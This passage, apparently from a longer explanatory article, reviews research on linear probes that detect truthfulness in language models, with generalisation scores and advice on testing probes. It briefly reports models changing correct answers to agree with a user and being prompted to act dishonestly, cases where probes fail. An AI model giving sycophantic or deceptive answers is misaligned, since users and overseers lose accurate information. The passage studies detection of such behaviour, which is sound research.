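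Recent studies have found clear limits to how well probes generalise. They score a probe by the chance that it ranks a random true or correct item above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." On lists of five cities it scored 0.57, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The model's activations therefore contained information about the longer lists that the probe trained on easy claims had not learned to find.

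In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B, including facts about the world, logic and the events of novels. Each probe scored above 0.95 on the kind it was trained on and did well on the others. The probes scored only about 0.55 when the model had changed its original answer, whether that answer was right or wrong, to agree with a user, or when it was prompted to pretend to be dishonest. A probe trained on all the situations together did well on all of them.

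The success with fiction also raises a doubt, because a probe that classifies "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true may be detecting agreement with a text, which is closer to following sources than to tracking facts. The failure when a user's opinion conflicts with the model's own answer is worrying too, because a test of truth labels depends on similar conflicts.

Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to stop probes from relying on features such as the length of an answer. They took right and wrong answers from three small models and added the word "True" or "False" to each. The probe had to predict whether the added word was accurate. Each answer appeared equally often with an accurate and an inaccurate word, so the probe could not beat chance using the answer alone. They trained the probes on TriviaQA,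 a set of quiz questions, and tested them on two other sets.

| Test questions | Probes with the added word | Ordinary probes |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, as in training | 0.69 to 0.76 | 0.62 to 0.77 |
| HaluEval | 0.68 to 0.74 | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| PopQA, with many obscure subjects | 0.57 to 0.68 | 0.54 to 0.64 |

The new probes did better in five of the six comparisons on unfamiliar questions. All their scores were above chance, but 0.57 is too low for labelling obscure claims, the ones that most need labels. The method also doesn't remove every shortcut. If correct answers tend to be short, a probe can predict that "True" is accurate after a short answer and "False" after a long one. It could combine popularity with the added word in the same way.

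A developer who uses a probe should therefore run it on all eight kinds of passage. If it scores "the bridge is Roman" above "the bridge dates from 1790", and ranks most other claims of these kinds the same way, it has probably learned how popular a claim is. Training it on a true and a false version of every claim would remove topic as a clue.

Even a probe that passes may not explain the model's answers. When Ying and colleagues shifted the model's activations along the direction that best marked truth in every situation, its answers became slightly worse. Shifting them along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers. A model can contain a truth signal and make little use of it, so the developer still has to test what the model answers and does.
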